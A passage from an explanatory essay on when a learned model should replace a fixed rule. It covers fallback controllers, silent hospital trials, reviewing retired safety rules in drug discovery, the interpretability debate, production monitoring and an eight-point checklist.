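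3. The module calculates how far the car would then need to stop if the simple controller took over, which is 21² / (2 × 6), or 36.75 metres.
4. If the car would have more room than that, the learned command goes ahead. Otherwise the simple controller brakes, and it stays in charge until the car is well within the safe range.

If the lorry is 60 metres ahead, the car would have 49.75 metres left after step 2, so the module allows the acceleration. If the lorry is 45 metres ahead, the car would have 34.75 metres left, so the simple controller brakes at once and the car stops with nearly 12 metres to spare.

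Engineers have to verify the braking, the decision module and the physical assumptions, but not the learned controller. The assumptions can still be wrong, since a car on ice may not brake at the assumed 6 metres per second squared. If the neural network that drives the car also supplies the distance to the lorry, a failure to detect the lorry will affect both the controller and the decision module. The decision module therefore needs a distance measurement that doesn't depend on that network.

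Simplex also needs a safe state to return to. A car can slow down and a welfare office can hold back a letter, but an airbag that has fired can't be reset during the crash. When an action can't be undone, the checks have to happen before the trigger fires.

### Running the model silently

Before letting a model act, its owner can run it on live cases while hiding its output from everyone who makes decisions. Hospitals call this a silent trial. It tests the model on current patients with the real data feed, and the model can't influence the labels because staff don't see its scores.

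In *The silent trial* (2022), Kwong, Erdman and colleagues describe a silent trial at a children's hospital. Their model predicted from ultrasound images whether a baby's swollen kidney had an obstruction. Its AUROC was 0.90 in development but 0.50 in the silent trial, which is no better than guessing. The team found that the babies' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the format of the images had all changed. After they corrected for these changes, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further sets of silent data. Without the silent trial, doctors would have received the useless scores.

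Running the old rule at the same time makes the comparison cheap. When both triggers fire on a case, or neither does, that case can't show which is better. Investigators only need to check the cases on which the two disagree. Suppose that among 10,000 patients both fire on 300, the rule alone on 200 and the model alone on 100:

| | Patients | Real cases | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the rule fired | 200 | 20 | 180 |
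| Only the model fired | 100 | 30 | 70 |

After 300 checks, the hospital knows that the model catches 10 more real cases than the rule and raises 110 fewer false alarms. It still doesn't know how many cases both triggers missed, and would have to check a random sample of the other patients to estimate that number.

A silent trial can't show how people will respond to the alarms, since nobody sees them. It also can't show what would have happened if the system had acted, which matters when the action changes the outcome, as braking does. Answering those questions requires a limited live trial.

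### Is the old protection still there?

A rule may protect people in ways that its replacement's test results don't show. In *Beyond survivorship bias*, Dunn and Beltran (2026) propose a way to check for this in drug discovery, called REGARD (Reassessing Evidence, Guardrails, and Authority for Responsible Discovery).

Chemists have long discarded compounds with features they associate with harm, such as a tendency to form reactive products in the liver. Hardly anyone tested the discarded compounds fully, so the models that predict drug safety have selective labels. Generative AI can now propose compounds like the discarded ones. A company that drops the old rule and relies on the safety model is using it to judge compounds for which it has little or no evidence, and this problem won't show up in the model's test scores.

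Dunn and Beltran separate the missing evidence from the missing protection. The company needs more evidence, or must limit its reliance on the model, if all of these are true:

- Past safety decisions left few relevant outcomes on record for this kind of compound.
- The new process proposes such compounds, or sends them to the model for a decision, often enough to matter.
- The model's prediction has a real effect on what happens next.

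The company must keep or replace the old protection if there is good reason to think the old rule reduced a real risk and nothing adequate now does the same job. If the rule is unsupported or redundant, the company can retire it without a substitute.

Their worked example shows how easily a company could misjudge the scale of the change. Suppose 8% of the compounds that chemists used to propose had a suspect feature, but only 1% of the fully tested ones did, and an AI generator now proposes 15%. Compared with the tested compounds, that looks like a 15-fold increase. The real increase is less than double, but the company can calculate it only with a record of what chemists proposed and rejected.

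A study described by Dunn and Beltran shows why a substitute needs testing against the risk itself. It covered 51 compounds that a company had abandoned because they were toxic to the liver. At least one of two laboratory tests detected a problem in 38 of them. A company relying on those tests alone might have let the other 13 through, although nobody established that all 51 would have harmed patients.

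The heart example favours replacing the rule. Drugs that block hERG, a channel in heart cells, can cause a dangerous heart rhythm, so developers used to treat blocking it as a warning sign. Verapamil, a common heart drug, blocks hERG but carries a low risk because it also blocks a calcium channel. Newer methods measure several channels and can tell such drugs apart from riskier ones. Dunn and Beltran would therefore judge a replacement by how well it covers the risk, not by how often it agrees with the old rule. A bank uses the weaker standard if it judges a new money-laundering model by how many of the bank's old reports the model reproduces.

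Asking the same questions would have exposed a fault in Robodebt. The department removed most of the staff review that had protected people from false debts and did not adequately replace it.

REGARD is harder to apply when nobody remembers why a rule exists, as with parts of the TCAS logic. Dunn and Beltran would record the reason as unknown and limit the model's authority according to how bad a mistake would be. This is cautious, but an organisation with poor records could keep a useless rule for years. Dunn and Beltran have not yet tested whether REGARD improves decisions. They propose an experiment comparing decisions made with and without the history of past exclusions, and would narrow or drop the extra requirements if that history didn't help.

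### Interpretable models or proven accuracy

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people should be able to follow how a model reaches a high-stakes decision (*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions…*, 2019). Many companies use an opaque model and add a second, simpler model to explain it. Rudin objects that the explanation can't be fully faithful, because if it were, it could replace the opaque model. An explanation that matches the opaque model in 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%, and users can't tell which cases those are.

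Rudin also denies that interpretable models are usually less accurate when the inputs are meaningful measurements. For example, a model with three short rules about age, sex and previous offences predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary American score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Rudin proposes that nobody should use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision if an interpretable one performs as well.

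In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that showing a system is accurate and reliable at a specific task matters more than explaining how it works. He points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and that they have also adopted treatments that had a convincing explanation but turned out to be useless or harmful. He would restrict a system to the task it has been shown to do well.

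Rudin and London disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. London's argument gives no reason to choose an opaque model over an equally accurate interpretable one, and Rudin's proposal doesn't rule out an opaque model that is much better, if the evidence for it is good. In practice, they disagree about how often opaque models are really more accurate and how far the tests of accuracy can be trusted.

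The comparison with aspirin is imperfect because an aspirin tablet is the same everywhere, while a learned model can change with each update. London's standard works best for a locked model with reliable labels and plenty of local cases. Where labels are poor, as in money laundering, nobody can prove accuracy well enough to meet it, so being able to interpret the model matters more.

But reading it isn't enough without outcome data, as Smart Check's open tables showed.

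A sensible policy is to fit a simple model first and require a complex one to beat it by a useful margin on local cases. The margin will often be small for tables of measurements and large for images. For images, an independent measurement, such as a crash sensor, is probably better protection than an explanation of the network.

### The cost of keeping a worse rule

Meeting conditions like these takes time, and a bad rule continues to do harm while its replacement is being tested. For example, a rule against any drug that blocks hERG deprives patients of safe drugs. Many hospitals were still using Epic's first sepsis model three years after Epic released a better one.

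Suppose, with invented figures, that a hospital group plans to use a new sepsis model for five years. There is an 80% chance that the model would catch 1,000 more cases a year than the current rule and a 20% chance that it would catch 2,000 fewer. If the group installs it immediately and never checks its performance, the average gain is 800 − 400 = 400 cases a year, or 2,000 over five years.

Suppose the group runs a six-month silent trial that shows which is true, and installs the model only if it is better. The expected gain is 0.8 × 1,000 × 4.5 years, or 3,600 cases, so the trial is well worth the delay. If the trial lasted more than two and a half years, installing the model at once would be better on average.

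The best trial length depends on the odds and on whether the group would notice a bad model in use. A long trial would be worth less if the group could detect the problem within months and withdraw the model. The calculation also suggests that a rule known to be bad justifies a shorter trial than a good one, because replacing it has more to gain and less to lose.

### Monitoring and updates

A learned trigger can become less accurate when the patients, cameras or criminals change, even though the software keeps running and producing valid scores. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) calls these silent failures. Its review of 94 sources describes a standard procedure in which the owner defines the expected behaviour and an acceptable range, then records the model's inputs, outputs and outcomes. If they leave that range, the owner fixes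 the data, restricts the system, retrains the model or returns to an earlier version.

There is little evidence that such monitoring works. Of the 78 sources that presented an approach or a tool, 45 reported no formal evaluation, 24 tested it offline or in controlled conditions, and only 9 tested it in live use. No source covered the whole system from incoming data to the final decision.

Confirmed outcomes are the best evidence of a decline, but they accumulate slowly. Suppose a sepsis alert's sensitivity falls from 80% to 70%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall, with a 5% risk of a false warning, a hospital needs about 110 confirmed cases. At 20 cases a month, that takes more than five months. For a smoke alarm or an airbag, real cases are so rare that one owner could never detect a decline this way.

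Owners therefore also watch for quicker signs, such as a change in the number of alarms or in the share of missing measurements. These can mislead, because a model may raise the same number of alarms for the wrong people. Owners can also keep the old rule running silently after the switch. If the rule and the model begin to disagree more often, something has changed, and owners can start by investigating the disagreements. This comparison works even if the rule is the worse trigger, as long as the rule stays the same.

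Regulators want monitoring, but the details are still to come. EASA expects organisations to assess safety continuously from operational data. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a monitoring plan, and the Commission must publish guidance on these plans, with a voluntary template, by September 2027.

An update needs its own test, even when the new model is more accurate. Rabanser and colleagues evaluated 15 models that power AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. Agents differ from triggers, but the result is a reason not to assume that a more capable version will be more reliable.

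### A list of criteria

The standards and cases support eight conditions for letting a learned model replace a rule. EASA recommends matching the effort to the risk and to how much people rely on the system without checking it, so a wiper needs much less effort than an airbag.

1. **A matched comparison.** The owner runs the model and the existing rule on the same cases, at the same sensitivity or the same number of alarms. Amsterdam lost this comparison when Smart Check replaced the caseworkers' screening.
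2. **Local testing.** The test uses the people, equipment and data that the model will meet. The kidney model that scored 0.90 in development was useless in its first silent trial.
3. **Stated limits of use.** The owner writes down where the model may operate and, as EASA suggests asking, what it should not be used for. The US Air Force's missile finder failed when the sensor and viewing angle changed.
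4. **A fallback.** A simpler mechanism can take over or limit the model, and it relies on a separate measurement where possible. Tesla kept its crash sensors when it added cameras to the airbag system.
5. **Monitoring for silent decline.** The owner checks confirmed outcomes, including a sample of cases in which the model stayed silent. A bank that counts only its alerts can't tell how many launderers it misses.
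6. **Control of updates.** The owner decides in advance which changes are allowed and what tests they must pass, as in the FDA's change plans. Miller and Blume showed that retraining can change individual predictions while average accuracy stays much the same.
7. **Records an auditor can use.** For each decision, the system stores the inputs, the score, the cut-off and the version of the model, including for cases that raised no alarm. The Dutch central bank could not understand why bunq's system had flagged some payments and not others.
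8. **A way back.** The old procedure stays in working order, and the owner decides beforehand what result will bring it back. Amsterdam could end its pilot because its caseworkers were still able to screen applications.
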